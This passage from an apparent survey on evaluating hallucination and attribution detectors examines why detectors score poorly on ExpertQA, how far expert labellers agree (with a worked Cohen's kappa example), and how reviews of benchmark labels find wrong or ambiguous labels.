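On the three datasets kept out of training, the best scores were 91.5, 87.7 and 79.0. ExpertQA is about 17 points below the next-hardest dataset. With 612 test claims, chance alone could move a score by about four points either way, so the ranking of the top models on ExpertQA is not reliable. The 17-point gap is far too large to be due to chance.

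ExpertQA supplied twice as many training claims as LFQA, where the best fine-tuned model reached 90.5, so a shortage of training data does not explain the gap. Stronger models did not help much either. When Li and colleagues prompted the models to reason step by step, GPT-4 scored 59.2 on ExpertQA and the weaker GPT-3.5 scored 60.4. Giving GPT-3.5 the question and the full answer as context made no difference or lowered scores, on average over the seven datasets. Li and colleagues traced most of the GPT-3.5 errors they examined to overlooked details, and about a quarter to annotators having seen more of the page than the model was given.

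One of the models in AttributionBench was the entailment model that Malaviya and colleagues had used, so the results show how fine-tuning affects it when the classes are balanced. Before fine-tuning, the model accepted 46% of supported claims and rejected 64% of unsupported ones. Afterwards it accepted 78% and rejected 40%, and its macro-F1 rose only from 54.5 to 57.1. Li and colleagues mixed ExpertQA with three other datasets for training, but the model again became much more likely to accept claims and only slightly better at distinguishing supported claims from unsupported ones. The greater tendency to accept claims probably explains most of the jump from 0.53 to 0.86 in the original test.

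### ExpertQA within LLM-AggreFact

Most developers now report scores on LLM-AggreFact instead. Tang and colleagues assembled it from ten existing datasets, and its maintainers later added an eleventh, RAGTruth. Each item consists of a document, a claim and a human label. Tang and colleagues wanted naturally occurring errors, so they left out datasets in which researchers had told a model to make mistakes. They also left out the biographies from FActScore. Its labellers could have consulted articles that a detector would not see, so many of their labels would have been wrong about whether the articles given to the detector supported the claim.

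To merge the datasets, Tang and colleagues counted full support as "supported" and partial support as "unsupported". From ExpertQA they took the claims whose evidence experts had marked complete, partial or incomplete, and ignored the experts' corrected versions. If a claim had several sources, they joined the sources into one text. They split ExpertQA at random into development and test halves, keeping all the claims about a question in the same half.

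In *HalluGuard*, Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025) compared 18 models on the eleven datasets. They ran four of the models themselves and copied the other results from the public leaderboard. The last column below gives the highest balanced accuracy among the 18 models on each dataset.

| Dataset | What the claims are | Test claims | Unsupported | Best score, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
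| AggreFact-CNN | News summaries | 558 | 10% | 69.1 |
| AggreFact-XSum | Shorter news summaries | 558 | 49% | 77.8 |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | Summaries of interviews | 726 | 24% | 76.0 |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | Summaries of city council meetings | 772 | 19% | 84.6 |
| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences | 358 | 69% | 83.0 |
| Reveal | Steps in a model's reasoning | 1,710 | 77% | 90.0 |
| ClaimVerify | Answers from AI search engines | 1,088 | 27% | 75.9 |
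| FactCheck-GPT | Atomic claims from model answers | 1,566 | 76% | 79.4 |
| ExpertQA | Answers to specialists' questions | 3,702 | 20% | 60.9 |
| LFQA | Answers to "Explain Like I'm Five" questions | 1,911 | 41% | 87.0 |
| RAGTruth | Answers based on retrieved documents | About 16,300 | 8% | 86.1 |

*ThinknCheck* reports 29,300 claims in the whole test set. More than half come from RAGTruth, but the leaderboard score is an unweighted mean over datasets, so WiCE's 358 claims count as much as RAGTruth's 16,300. ExpertQA makes up one eleventh of the score, so a detector can rank near the top while doing badly on specialist questions.

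The best score on ExpertQA is eight points lower than on any other dataset in the table. Good and mediocre detectors also score almost the same on it. Llama-3.1-8B, a small general model, scored 57.8, three points below the best result, but it trailed the best by 12 points on RAGTruth and nine on LFQA. The best score on ExpertQA rose only 0.9 points in about eighteen months. In Tang and colleagues' original tests, the best model scored 60.0, GPT-4 scored 59.2 and their own small checker scored 59.0. By October 2025 the best score was 60.9.

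LLM-AggreFact and AttributionBench use different versions of ExpertQA. AttributionBench has about 2,760 unsupported claims from ExpertQA, including its training data, while the two halves of LLM-AggreFact's version have about 1,560 in total. The two teams must have selected or sorted the claims differently. Detectors scored about 60 on both versions, which makes it less likely that one team's processing caused the low scores.

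Several other explanations do not hold up well:

- **Long evidence.** Documents in ExpertQA average about 500 words. Those in ClaimVerify average more than 1,800, and detectors do much better there.
- **Few unsupported claims.** RAGTruth has an even smaller share of them, and the best score there is 86.1.
- **A badly chosen threshold.** Tang and colleagues tried choosing a separate threshold for each dataset on the development data. Their checker's score on ExpertQA went from 59.0 to 58.6.
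- **Several facts in one sentence.** They also split the sentences into atomic claims and required every one to pass. GPT-4 rose from 59.2 to 59.6, and their checker fell to 57.5.
- **Sentences that make no sense alone.** A claim may begin with "it" or "this treatment". Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite claims so that they could stand by themselves, which changed 47% of those in ExpertQA. GPT-4's score as a detector rose to 60.1, and their checker's fell to 58.4.

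None of these experiments tests whether the detectors lack specialist knowledge. Recognizing that a passage supports a claim about gallic acid might require some knowledge of chemistry, which splitting or rewriting the claim would not provide.

By November 2026, the five decision models leading the leaderboard were Jev from Type-Safe, Clef from Cloudflare, Decider from Perplexity, d1-ultra from Liquid AI and Nimble from Bespoke Labs, according to Hobbs and Hinson. The best averages are now near 79, up from 77.6 in Bergeron and colleagues' comparison, a gain of under two points in a year. Because the average covers eleven datasets, it doesn't show how much of that gain came from ExpertQA.

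### The best recent results

Some evidence suggests that a strong LLM judge can do somewhat better than the older detectors on the original labels. Ding and colleagues used AttributionBench's version of ExpertQA. The best of eight automatic scorers had an AUROC of 0.618, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 0.731. Claude's figure comes from only 102 claims, because it returned no usable score for another 18, so the true value could easily be several points higher or lower.

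Much higher scores come from a version of the data with different labels. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, tested 15 detectors on LLM-AggreFact and one further dataset after another team, Seo and colleagues, had cleaned out labels that they considered wrong or ambiguous. These are the macro-F1 scores of some of them on ExpertQA:

| Detector | ExpertQA, cleaned labels | Mean of all 12 datasets |
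|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 82.6 | 86.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 80.7 | 84.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.3 | 83.0 |
| FaithLens | 79.6 | 86.4 |
| o3 | 79.6 | 82.1 |
| AlignScore | 75.0 | 75.6 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 72.9 | 80.7 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 68.8 | 75.8 |
| GPT-4o | 68.3 | 76.1 |

FaithLens is Si and colleagues' own 8-billion-parameter checker. They first trained it on verdicts and explanations from DeepSeek-V3.2, keeping only examples where the verdict matched the existing label and the explanation made that label easier to predict. They then rewarded the checker for correct verdicts and for explanations that led a small, untrained model to the right verdict. Checking all 1,200 claims cost about $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2.

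ExpertQA contributes only about 100 of the 1,200 claims, which are spread over 12 datasets. With so few claims, the three-point gap between GPT-5.2 and FaithLens could well be chance. The 14-point gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o is less likely to be chance. Both models were tested on the same claims and labels, so if the gap is real, it reflects a better detector.

But the cleaning seems to matter a great deal as well. Three of these detectors also appear in Bergeron and colleagues' comparison, which used the original labels:

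| Detector | ExpertQA, original labels | Mean, original labels | ExpertQA, cleaned labels | Mean, cleaned labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.6 | 75.9 | 68.3 | 76.1 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 58.5 | 74.4 | 68.8 | 75.8 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 59.2 | 77.4 | 72.9 | 80.7 |

The detectors were not improved between the two sets of results, but the original results are balanced accuracies and those on the cleaned labels are macro-F1 scores, so subtracting one from the other gives only a rough idea of the change. The means are a useful check because the measure changed there too. GPT-4o's mean hardly moved, while its score on ExpertQA rose by nine points. MiniCheck gained about three points on average and 14 on ExpertQA. AlignScore, an older checker with 355 million parameters, rose from 58.3 on ExpertQA in Tang and colleagues' tests to 75.0 on the cleaned labels.

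That does not prove that the original labels were bad. Removing the claims on which people disagree makes any test easier, and someone who cleans a dataset can make mistakes or favour the verdicts that models tend to give. The sample is also small. Still, a balanced accuracy of 60 on the original labels is hard to interpret as a measure of the detectors' ability alone. When a detector rejects a claim that an expert marked "complete", the detector may have missed something in the evidence, the expert may have read it too quickly, or the claim may be one on which two competent people would disagree. Asking a second expert can help to separate these cases.

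## How far do experts agree with one another?

ExpertQA has only one expert's verdict on each claim, so it cannot show how often a second expert would agree. Studies in which several people labelled the same claims give some idea. In the largest such study with clinicians, the clinicians agreed on 67 to 89% of claims, depending on the text, but they agreed far less on which claims were unsupported. Labellers who had a verified correct answer for comparison agreed almost every time.

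### Allowing for chance

Suppose experts A and B judge the same 200 claims, and each of them calls 80% of the claims supported.

| | B: supported | B: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: supported | 145 | 15 | 160 |
| A: unsupported | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

They agree on 170 claims, or 85%. But two people who labelled at random, each saying "supported" 80% of the time, would also agree quite often. Both would say "supported" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of claims and "unsupported" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, which makes 68%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining 32% the experts achieve:

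kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.53

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative for less agreement than chance. In 1977, the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed calling values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". If A and B had each called half the claims supported, the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70.

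The lower value reflects real disagreement about which claims to flag. At least one expert flagged 55 of the 200 claims, but both flagged only 25. A detector that gave the same labels as expert B would have a balanced accuracy of about 77% against expert A's labels.

Raw agreement can be much higher than kappa when unsupported claims are rare. In *CARE* (2026), two clinicians looked for hallucinated sentences in medical summaries. Of 228 sentences in one dataset, one clinician flagged 12 and the other 6, with 4 in common. They agreed on 96% of the sentences, but kappa was 0.42. Of 465 sentences in another dataset, they flagged 32 and 28, with 24 in common, and kappa was 0.79.

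Kappa is also unstable when a label is very rare. Two annotators in *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) checked 240 texts for one kind of unsupported number and disagreed about only one text. That disagreement lowered kappa to 0.80.

### ExpertQA's own check

Malaviya and colleagues checked the experts' labels in engineering and medicine, where they had expertise. They took 60 questions from each field, with answers drawn evenly from the six systems. For every claim, they recorded whether they agreed with the original expert's label on each property, such as support or factuality. For most properties, they agreed with more than 85% of the labels.

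If the two sides agreed on support for 85% of claims, and each called 80% of claims supported, kappa would be 0.53, as in the worked case. The paper gives only percentages, so the real value could be higher or lower. Most properties also had more than two options, which tends to reduce chance agreement.

For this check, the researchers saw the original label and decided whether to accept it, instead of labelling independently. Someone who sees "probably correct" may find it reasonable, even if they would have chosen "definitely correct" or "unsure" on their own. The researchers had also built the dataset, so they were not neutral reviewers. Both factors probably raised the agreement.

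The sample was also narrow, covering 2 of the 32 fields and about 5% of the questions, or roughly 700 claims at the average answer length. Engineers and doctors can often consult standards or clinical guidelines, whereas two specialists in visual arts or political science may have nothing comparable to settle a disagreement. Malaviya and colleagues acknowledge that experts in the same field can differ on the more subjective properties. Their check is decent evidence against widespread careless labelling in two fields, but a poor estimate of how often a second expert would have given the same label.

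### When several clinicians judge the same claims

*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested SourceCheckup, a procedure in which GPT-4 judges whether a cited web page supports a medical statement. Three US doctors reviewed 284 pairs of statements and sources from GPT-4's answers to 72 questions. Any two doctors agreed on 83 to 88% of the pairs, with an average of 85.2%.

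Wu and colleagues do not report kappa. Across the whole study, GPT-4's sources supported only about 42% of its statements, so the supported and unsupported classes were probably closer in size than in ExpertQA. That would put kappa nearer 0.7 than 0.5. However, the three doctors each judged whether GPT-4's verdict on the pair was correct, so they all saw the same suggested answer. This may have made their answers more similar to one another's as well as to GPT-4's.

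GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' majority verdict 88% of the time, which Wu and colleagues compare with the 85.2% average agreement between individual doctors. But a majority vote cancels out some individual slips, so it is easier to agree with than one doctor's opinion. GPT-4 agreed with the individual doctors 85, 88 and 81% of the time, an average of just under 85%, which is about as often as they agreed with one another.

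Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, collected far more labels. For each of 100 patients, they took two summaries of a hospital stay, one written by a clinician and one by a language model. They divided the summaries into 13,290 statements, some of them whole sentences and others atomic claims. Three clinicians from a group of 25 compared each statement with the patient's medical notes, and each chose "Supported", "Not Supported" (contradicted or only partly supported) or "Not Addressed" (not mentioned).

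| Who wrote the summary | Unit | Agreement on all statements | Gwet's AC1 | Agreement where at least one clinician chose "Not Supported" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Atomic claim | 88.5% | 0.88 | 34.0% |
| Language model | Sentence | 84.7% | 0.83 | 31.4% |
| Clinician | Atomic claim | 73.3% | 0.64 | 33.2% |
| Clinician | Sentence | 66.6% | 0.52 | 32.1% |

Gwet's AC1 also corrects for chance, but its estimate of chance agreement is much lower when one label dominates. For experts A and B, AC1 would be 0.78, compared with a kappa of 0.53, so AC1 values are not directly comparable with kappas.

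The last column, which covers statements that at least one clinician marked "Not Supported", matters most for detectors. The published counts imply that all three clinicians agreed on about two-thirds of all statements, but on only about 6% of those in this group. Some drop is inevitable because a single dissenting "Not Supported" puts a statement in the group, but this drop is very large. Part of the disagreement comes from having two negative labels. Two clinicians may both think that a statement lacks support and still disagree about whether the notes contradict it or fail to mention it. A test with one "unsupported" class would remove that kind of disagreement.

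The clinicians' own summaries were harder to judge because the clinicians knew things that weren't in the notes, from records in other parts of the hospital and from talking to patients and colleagues. About 20% of the sentences in these summaries were also fragments, instructions or questions rather than proper statements.

Agreement was much lower in *Decide less, communicate more* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which gave five clinical experts health claims from Reddit, each with the abstracts of ten clinical trials. In the final round, all five experts judged the same five claims. Kappa was 0.12 for whether the abstracts supported the claim and −0.18 for the experts' own clinical opinion.

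The kappa for support overstates how much the experts disagreed, although Joseph and colleagues take it as a sign that experts cannot converge on such claims. Of the 25 verdicts, 20 were "No Relevant Abstracts", and all five experts gave that verdict for three of the five claims. When one label makes up 80% of the verdicts, chance agreement is at least 64%, so disagreement over the other two claims is enough to bring kappa close to zero. The ratings of the 50 separate abstracts are better evidence. Kappa was 0.71 for whether a trial tested the relevant treatment, but only 0.20 for whether it measured the relevant outcome and 0.16 for whether it was relevant overall. The experts often disagreed about what counted as evidence before they judged whether it supported the claim.

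### The ScholarQA-CS2 study

Clinicians' agreement does not show what happens when specialists judge answers to questions they wrote themselves, as they did for ExpertQA. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, tried this at the Allen Institute for AI with ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of computer-science questions that AI systems answer with long, cited reports. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores the reports on four measures:

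- **Answer recall** is the share of necessary points that the report covers.
- **Answer relevance** is the share of paragraphs that address the question.
- **Citation precision** is the share of citations that at least partly support their claims.
- **Citation recall** is the share of claims that their citations fully support.

Hwang and colleagues hired five people through the freelancing site Upwork at an average of $31 an hour. Four had PhDs and one had a master's degree; four specialised in computer science and one in mathematics. For each randomly assigned question, they read three reports and ranked them by their own preference, with ties allowed. This took 45 to 50 minutes. Two people ranked each set of reports. Across 200 questions and 600 pairs of reports, they agreed on the winner, or on a tie, 55.0% of the time. If wins for either side and ties were equally common, they would agree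 33% of the time by chance, and kappa would be about 0.33.

Ties account for much of the disagreement. Hwang and colleagues say that agreement rises to 82.9% with half credit for cases in which only one person declared a tie. But half credit could raise agreement from 55.0% to at most 77.5%. The 82.9% figure is consistent with full credit, which would mean that the two people picked opposite winners for about 17% of pairs. Agreement was also lower when the reports were more similar, at 55.3% for the two best systems compared with 73.1% for one strong and one weak system. The experts compared whole reports, so these figures do not show how often they would agree on whether a source supports a claim.

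#### Depth of expertise

Hwang and colleagues then had experts score reports on each of the four measures in two settings. The four computer scientists were "near experts" when they judged reports on existing questions they had picked as close to their own field. All five people were "deep experts" when they judged reports on questions they had written about their own research. The table shows how often the expert and the LLM judge agreed on which of two reports was better.

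| What they compared | Near experts (60 pairs) | Deep experts (75 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's preference and judge's overall score | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| Answer relevance | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Answer recall | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Citation precision | 50.0% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 63.3% | 53.3% |

On most of the overall comparisons, the judge agreed more closely with the near experts. Hwang and colleagues conclude that LLM judges can replace a general researcher but not someone with deep knowledge of the topic. The evidence is weak because, with so few pairs, a gap of eight or ten points could easily be chance. The two settings also differed in their questions, annotators and one of the systems that wrote the reports. Depth of expertise and who wrote the question changed together, so their effects cannot be separated. In these comparisons, Hwang and colleagues also measured agreement only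 between experts and the LLM judge, not among experts.

In a further exercise, the experts reviewed 151 passages where they had disagreed with the judge about relevance, and saw the judge's reasoning if there was any. In both settings, they insisted on their own answer only 15 to 17% of the time. Near experts switched to the judge's answer more often, while deep experts more often said that either answer was defensible, perhaps because people who know a topic well see more reasonable ways to answer. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant (p = 0.004), but the test treated the 151 decisions as independent even though they came from only five people.

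#### The follow-up on citations

In the main study, experts had chosen which claims to check, and the LLM judge had often chosen different ones. Hwang and colleagues therefore gave a fixed set of 80 claims, with excerpts from the cited papers, to 15 researchers in AI and language processing. The researchers could call a claim fully supported only if the sources backed every aspect of it. They agreed with the LLM judge on full support for 69% of claims and on single citations in 75% of cases. When they disagreed on full support, the judge was more lenient 85% of the time.

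Researchers found many claims from one system, Elicit, confusing. Without those claims, agreement rose to 75% and 81%. Because it is based on only 80 claims, the 69% could be off by about ten points either way. The follow-up does not report agreement between the researchers themselves, so it is unclear whether the judge was unusually lenient or another researcher would also have passed some of those claims.

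### When labellers have the right answer

Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026) report much higher agreement in *Halluscoring 2026*. They ran a competition for programs that detect hallucinations in Arabic answers. One dataset has 14,059 answers from 17 language models to 827 questions. Two annotators compared each answer with a verified correct answer and supporting evidence, then marked it as hallucinated or not. The annotators' kappa was between 0.94 and 0.98 for every model.

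In one example, a model was asked when the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University and answered "1945". Someone working without a reference might find that year in a biography and mark the answer correct. The annotators had a verified answer, which was that he graduated from the University of Damascus in 1945, so they could see that the model's answer relied on a false premise.

The competition's other dataset has 4,000 questions on Islamic knowledge, history, science and geography. An expert in each subject verified the reference answers, and two trained research assistants then reviewed the material independently. Even with reference answers, agreement fell as the labels became more detailed, from a kappa of 0.92 for whether an answer was hallucinated to 0.86 for the broad type of hallucination and 0.80 for the detailed type.

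In this method, experts do most of their work on the reference answer, and labelling then largely means comparing other answers with it. This suits questions with one settled answer, but only about a fifth of ExpertQA's questions have one. A reference answer would not help much with open-ended requests, such as advice on teaching a teenager to sing.

### Why agreement varies so much

Comparisons between studies are rough because the studies differ in many ways. The best evidence comes from cases where the same people did two tasks. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, two annotators sorted 660 answers about a capital city and reached a kappa of 0.99. They also judged whether 240 stories about bushfires were responsive to the request, and reached a kappa of only 0.12. They were evidently careful enough to label consistently, but "responsive" was too vague a standard.

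Vague claims cause disagreement, as vague labels do. In *NewsBench* (2026), experts who checked news claims reached an alpha (a measure similar to kappa) of only 0.39. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem. Experts can accept the same evidence and still disagree about whether it covers "most states". The Reddit claims that Joseph and colleagues used include one that herbs help with "regulating the cycle". Some experts took this to mean easing menstrual symptoms, while others thought it meant skipping periods altogether.

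In Chung and colleagues' data, agreement was four to seven points higher for atomic claims than for sentences, since a sentence can contain both supported and unsupported facts. But splitting text into claims can also create nonsense. A language model turned a list of tests and findings into the claim that a heart ultrasound had shown no infection around the eyes, which a heart ultrasound cannot show.

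Experts seem to agree less when the evidence is longer. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), two medical experts checked facts from AI-written conclusions against full systematic reviews and agreed 69% of the time, with a kappa of 0.52. They agreed 83% of the time when they checked whether facts appeared in the much shorter AI-written conclusions. The first task also had three labels instead of two, so length may explain only part of the gap.

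Guidelines and discussion have mixed results. The same two medical experts went from 64% to 72% agreement on the harder task after discussing their differences, and a third doctor settled the remaining cases. Joseph and colleagues' experts met for four hours across three rounds, with revised instructions, and still agreed poorly. Discussion can resolve different readings of a rule, but not disagreements that arise because a Reddit user's meaning is unclear or because nobody has run the relevant trial.

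Time probably matters too, though none of these studies varied it on purpose. Chung and colleagues' clinicians spent 1,618 hours on about 40,000 labels, or 2.4 minutes per label. ExpertQA's experts had about as long for each claim, but they had to make several judgements and a revision in that time. They also had less training than SciFact's labellers and often had longer evidence to read, so two of them would probably agree less about support than SciFact's labellers did (kappa 0.75). They would probably agree even less about factuality, because each would work from their own knowledge and a little browsing, and they might not look at the same evidence.

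High agreement would not prove that the labels were right. Two annotators who use the same faulty reference answer will make the same mistake, and kappa will count it as agreement. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested accuracy directly in *DeepFact*. They asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from long AI-written research reports in their own fields, and hid claims with known answers among the rest. The specialists got 60.8% of the hidden claims right, although they knew that the task contained tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. Four out of five hidden claims contained a planted error, so even if the specialists misjudged every sound claim, they must also have misjudged about a quarter of the planted errors.

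## How many labels are wrong or have no single right answer?

When two labellers disagree, at least one label may be wrong, but the disagreement does not show which. Several teams searched existing benchmarks for wrong labels by running strong language models on the same claims and reviewing those where a model disagreed with the human label. They counted roughly 6 to 21% of labels as wrong, depending on the dataset, and one team set aside a further 9% of claims as ambiguous. In a small sample from ExpertQA, reviewers did not uphold at least two in five "unsupported" labels. All these figures are rough, because the reviews could not find mistakes that the models shared with the labellers, and most of the reviewers were AI researchers, not specialists in the subject of the claim.

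### A review that includes ExpertQA

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, took claims from 14 datasets. Eleven were those in LLM-AggreFact, and the others were SciFact, Hover (claims that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles) and CoverBench (claims about complex material such as financial tables). After filtering out statements too vague to check, they had 1,749 claims, half of them labelled "attributable" and half "not attributable". They searched for doubtful labels in three steps:

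1. Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judge every claim and explain their verdicts. For 40% of the claims, at least one model disagrees with the human label.
2. Three LLM judges, all running on the smaller GPT-4o-mini, read the explanations. One checks that the explanation covers every part of the claim, one that it leads to the verdict, and one that each step is sound. A claim stays on the list only if all three approve, which leaves 344 claims.
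3. Two people from a group of five of the researchers read the document, the claim and the model's explanation. Each decides whether the reasoning is correct and whether any point in it is debatable.

If both reviewers found the reasoning correct and nothing debatable, the original label counted as wrong. If both found the reasoning incorrect and nothing debatable, the model counted as wrong. All other cases counted as ambiguous.

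| Outcome | Claims | Share of the 344 reviewed | Share of all 1,749 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label wrong | 117 | 34% | 6.7% |
| Ambiguous | 159 | 46% | 9.1% |
| Model wrong | 68 | 20% | 3.9% |

Seo and colleagues corrected the 117 labels and published the 1,590 unambiguous claims as ClearFacts. The 159 ambiguous ones became a separate set, GrayFacts.

How many labels count as wrong rather than ambiguous depends partly on how carefully reviewers check them. The two reviewers spent about four minutes on each claim and at first agreed only 52.4% of the time. They then went back over 171 claims to separate mistakes from real differences of opinion. Reviewers who skipped this second pass would have reported more ambiguous claims and fewer wrong labels.

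The reviewers judged 14 of ExpertQA's 100 claims ambiguous, the largest share in any of the 14 datasets. The number of "not attributable" claims fell from 50 to 29, while "attributable" claims rose from 50 to 57. The reviewers therefore corrected or removed at least 21 of the 50 original "not attributable" labels, and changed at least seven of them to "attributable". Across all 14 datasets, the "not attributable" class shrank by only 20%. SciFact, whose labellers worked under close supervision, had one ambiguous claim in 90.

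The failure rate for ExpertQA's "not attributable" labels is based on only 50 labels, so with sampling error alone the true rate could be anywhere from about 28 to 56%. Seo and colleagues also warn against applying their combined figure of 16% wrong or ambiguous labels to the full datasets, because they filtered the claims and balanced the two classes.

They sorted the ambiguous claims into four kinds, with 2.5% left over:

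| Kind of ambiguity | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual: the document is incomplete or indirect | 37.7% | The document describes a photographer called Richardson, and the claim is about Terry Richardson. |
| Linguistic: the wording has more than one reading | 29.6% | A betting company says of an offensive tweet, "It was a joke, and no offense was meant". The claim is that it apologised. |
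| Knowledge: the reader needs a fact from outside the document | 20.1% | The reader has to know that the "Red Devils" are the football club Manchester United. |
| Numerical: the verdict depends on rounding | 10.1% | The document gives the average weight of American men as 197.9 pounds, and the claim says "around 198". |

The label on the 197.9 example looks simply wrong, since 197.9 is around 198 on any ordinary reading. A written rule about background knowledge would settle the football example, but no rule is likely to settle whether the betting company apologised. If a benchmark scores detectors on such a claim, they gain points by guessing one labeller's reading.

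### Four datasets from *TRUE*

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) had earlier used a similar method with a better safeguard. The researchers took 160 examples from each of four datasets in *TRUE*, gave them to GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 with four different prompts each, and averaged the resulting probabilities. When the combined verdict differed from the label, two of the researchers judged the example independently, in shuffled order, without seeing the original label or the models' verdict. They then discussed their disagreements.

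| Dataset | What it contains | Models differ from label | Label wrong | Lower bound for the full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEGIN | Chatbot replies based on Wikipedia | 34.4% | 21.2% | 15.8% |
| MNBM | News summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 11.6% |
| VitaminC | Claims about revised Wikipedia sentences | 17.5% | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 3.0% |

These percentages work out to about 84 wrong labels among 182 disagreements, so the original label was right slightly more often than the models were. A disagreement was much stronger evidence of a wrong label when the models were more confident. When they were more than 95% sure of a verdict that contradicted the label, the label was wrong over two-thirds of the time.

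Some errors are clear mistakes. In PAWS, a source mentions a man's "twin Charles" and the paraphrase calls Charles his "twin father", yet the two texts are labelled as matching. Whether others count as errors depends on the labelling rules. In BEGIN, a source calls Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the reply is "She is the nominee in 2016". The reviewers thought the source supported this, but the original labellers may have objected to the unexplained "she".

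Nahum and colleagues also had workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, label 400 examples, with three workers judging each one. They rejected about half of the submitted work, mainly because the written explanations were meaningless or copied. Even in the accepted work, agreement was barely above chance, with a Fleiss's kappa (a version of kappa for several labellers) of 0.07. The two researchers reached 0.49 on a harder set of examples before their discussion and 0.85 after it. Most of the changes were from "consistent" to "inconsistent", because one researcher had spotted a fault that the other had missed.

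GPT-4's labels had a kappa of 0.71 across four prompts, and PaLM 2's had 0.75. Nahum and colleagues describe this as close to expert-level agreement, but it measures only how consistent each model is with itself. Agreement among four different models was lower, with a kappa of 0.52. The comparison is also unfair to paid workers in general, because the workers in the study had passed only minimal checks. Nahum and colleagues acknowledge that trained workers may do better.

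### Reviewers who see the models' reasons

Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023) used an early version of this method in *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*. They examined 101 news summaries in AggreFact that the dataset labelled consistent but GPT-4 called inconsistent. An annotator read GPT-4's explanations and found that 80 identified a real fault, at least in part. The researchers concluded that at least 6% of the labels in AggreFact were wrong. They did not check summaries that the dataset labelled inconsistent but GPT-4 called consistent, because a reader can quickly verify an alleged fault but must reread the whole document to verify that there is none.

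Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues took this further in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), using all 235 news summaries in QAGS-C and all 1,600 in SummEval, both from *TRUE*. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked each summary, gave a reason and copied out the first unsupported phrase they found. The two models and the dataset label did not all agree on 41 summaries in QAGS-C and 242 in SummEval. Two of the researchers reviewed all 41 from QAGS-C and the first 100 from SummEval.

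The two reviewers saw the original label and both models' reasons, but at first they did not see each other's decisions. They used their own understanding of "hallucination". They agreed on 88% of the QAGS-C cases and 83% of the SummEval cases, then discussed the rest.

| Who disagreed with the dataset label | QAGS-C: reviewers took the models' side | SummEval: reviewers took the models' side |
|---|---|---|
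| Both models | 15 of 21 | 55 of 63 |
| Gemini alone | 6 of 8 | 20 of 27 |
| GPT alone | 1 of 12 | 3 of 10 |

The reviewers overturned 22 of the 235 labels in QAGS-C, or 9%. Measured against the new labels, Gemini's accuracy on that dataset rose from 87.7% to 96.2% and GPT's from 86.0% to 90.2%. The totals for SummEval are less certain because Atasoy and colleagues assumed that the 142 unreviewed cases would have turned out like the first 100.

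The models' fluent explanations may have swayed the reviewers. The reviewers agreed with the models in 43 of the 44 cases where both models reported a hallucination missing from the label, but in only 27 of the 40 where both found nothing wrong with a summary labelled as hallucinated. This gap could arise because a highlighted phrase and a confident reason are persuasive, or because faults are easier to confirm once pointed out. Separating these two causes would require a second group of reviewers who did not see the models' reasons. Atasoy and colleagues accept that the reasons can influence decisions, but mostly regard this as a benefit.

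The reviewers did not accept all of GPT's lone objections, but this is weak evidence of their independence because they also saw Gemini's opposing view. The tie-break rule is harder to defend because it could let the models under test determine the labels used to score them. If the two reviewers still disagreed after their discussion, a majority vote among the reviewers, the two models and the original label decided the final label. The reviewers' votes cancelled out, so whenever the two models agreed, their label won.

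*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of paid annotators, treats the same risk as a case of anchoring, the tendency to favour the first plausible option one sees. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on labelling what people reveal about themselves in text, used a simple safeguard by hiding the model's output until the person had made a first judgement. Nahum and colleagues' reviewers never saw the models' verdicts. Seo and colleagues' reviewers read the explanation before deciding, and their instructions encouraged them to consult ChatGPT, though not to trust it fully. They still rejected 68 explanations that all three LLM judges had approved. In one of these, GPT-4o had counted 13 patients in a group of 14 and got the infection rate wrong.

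The reviews also point to errors in opposite directions. In Seo and colleagues' sample of CNN news summaries, "not attributable" labels fell from 47 to 21, which suggests that the original labellers were too strict. Atasoy and colleagues' reviewers raised the share of hallucinated summaries in QAGS-C from 51.9 to 56.2%, which suggests that the labellers were too lenient. The two reviews used different standards as well as different datasets. Seo and colleagues told their four models that a document need only strongly imply a claim, whereas Atasoy and colleagues' prompt counted any information "not supported by the article" as a hallucination. Such a review therefore partly measures the difference between the old labelling rule and the new one.

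### What a review of disagreements misses

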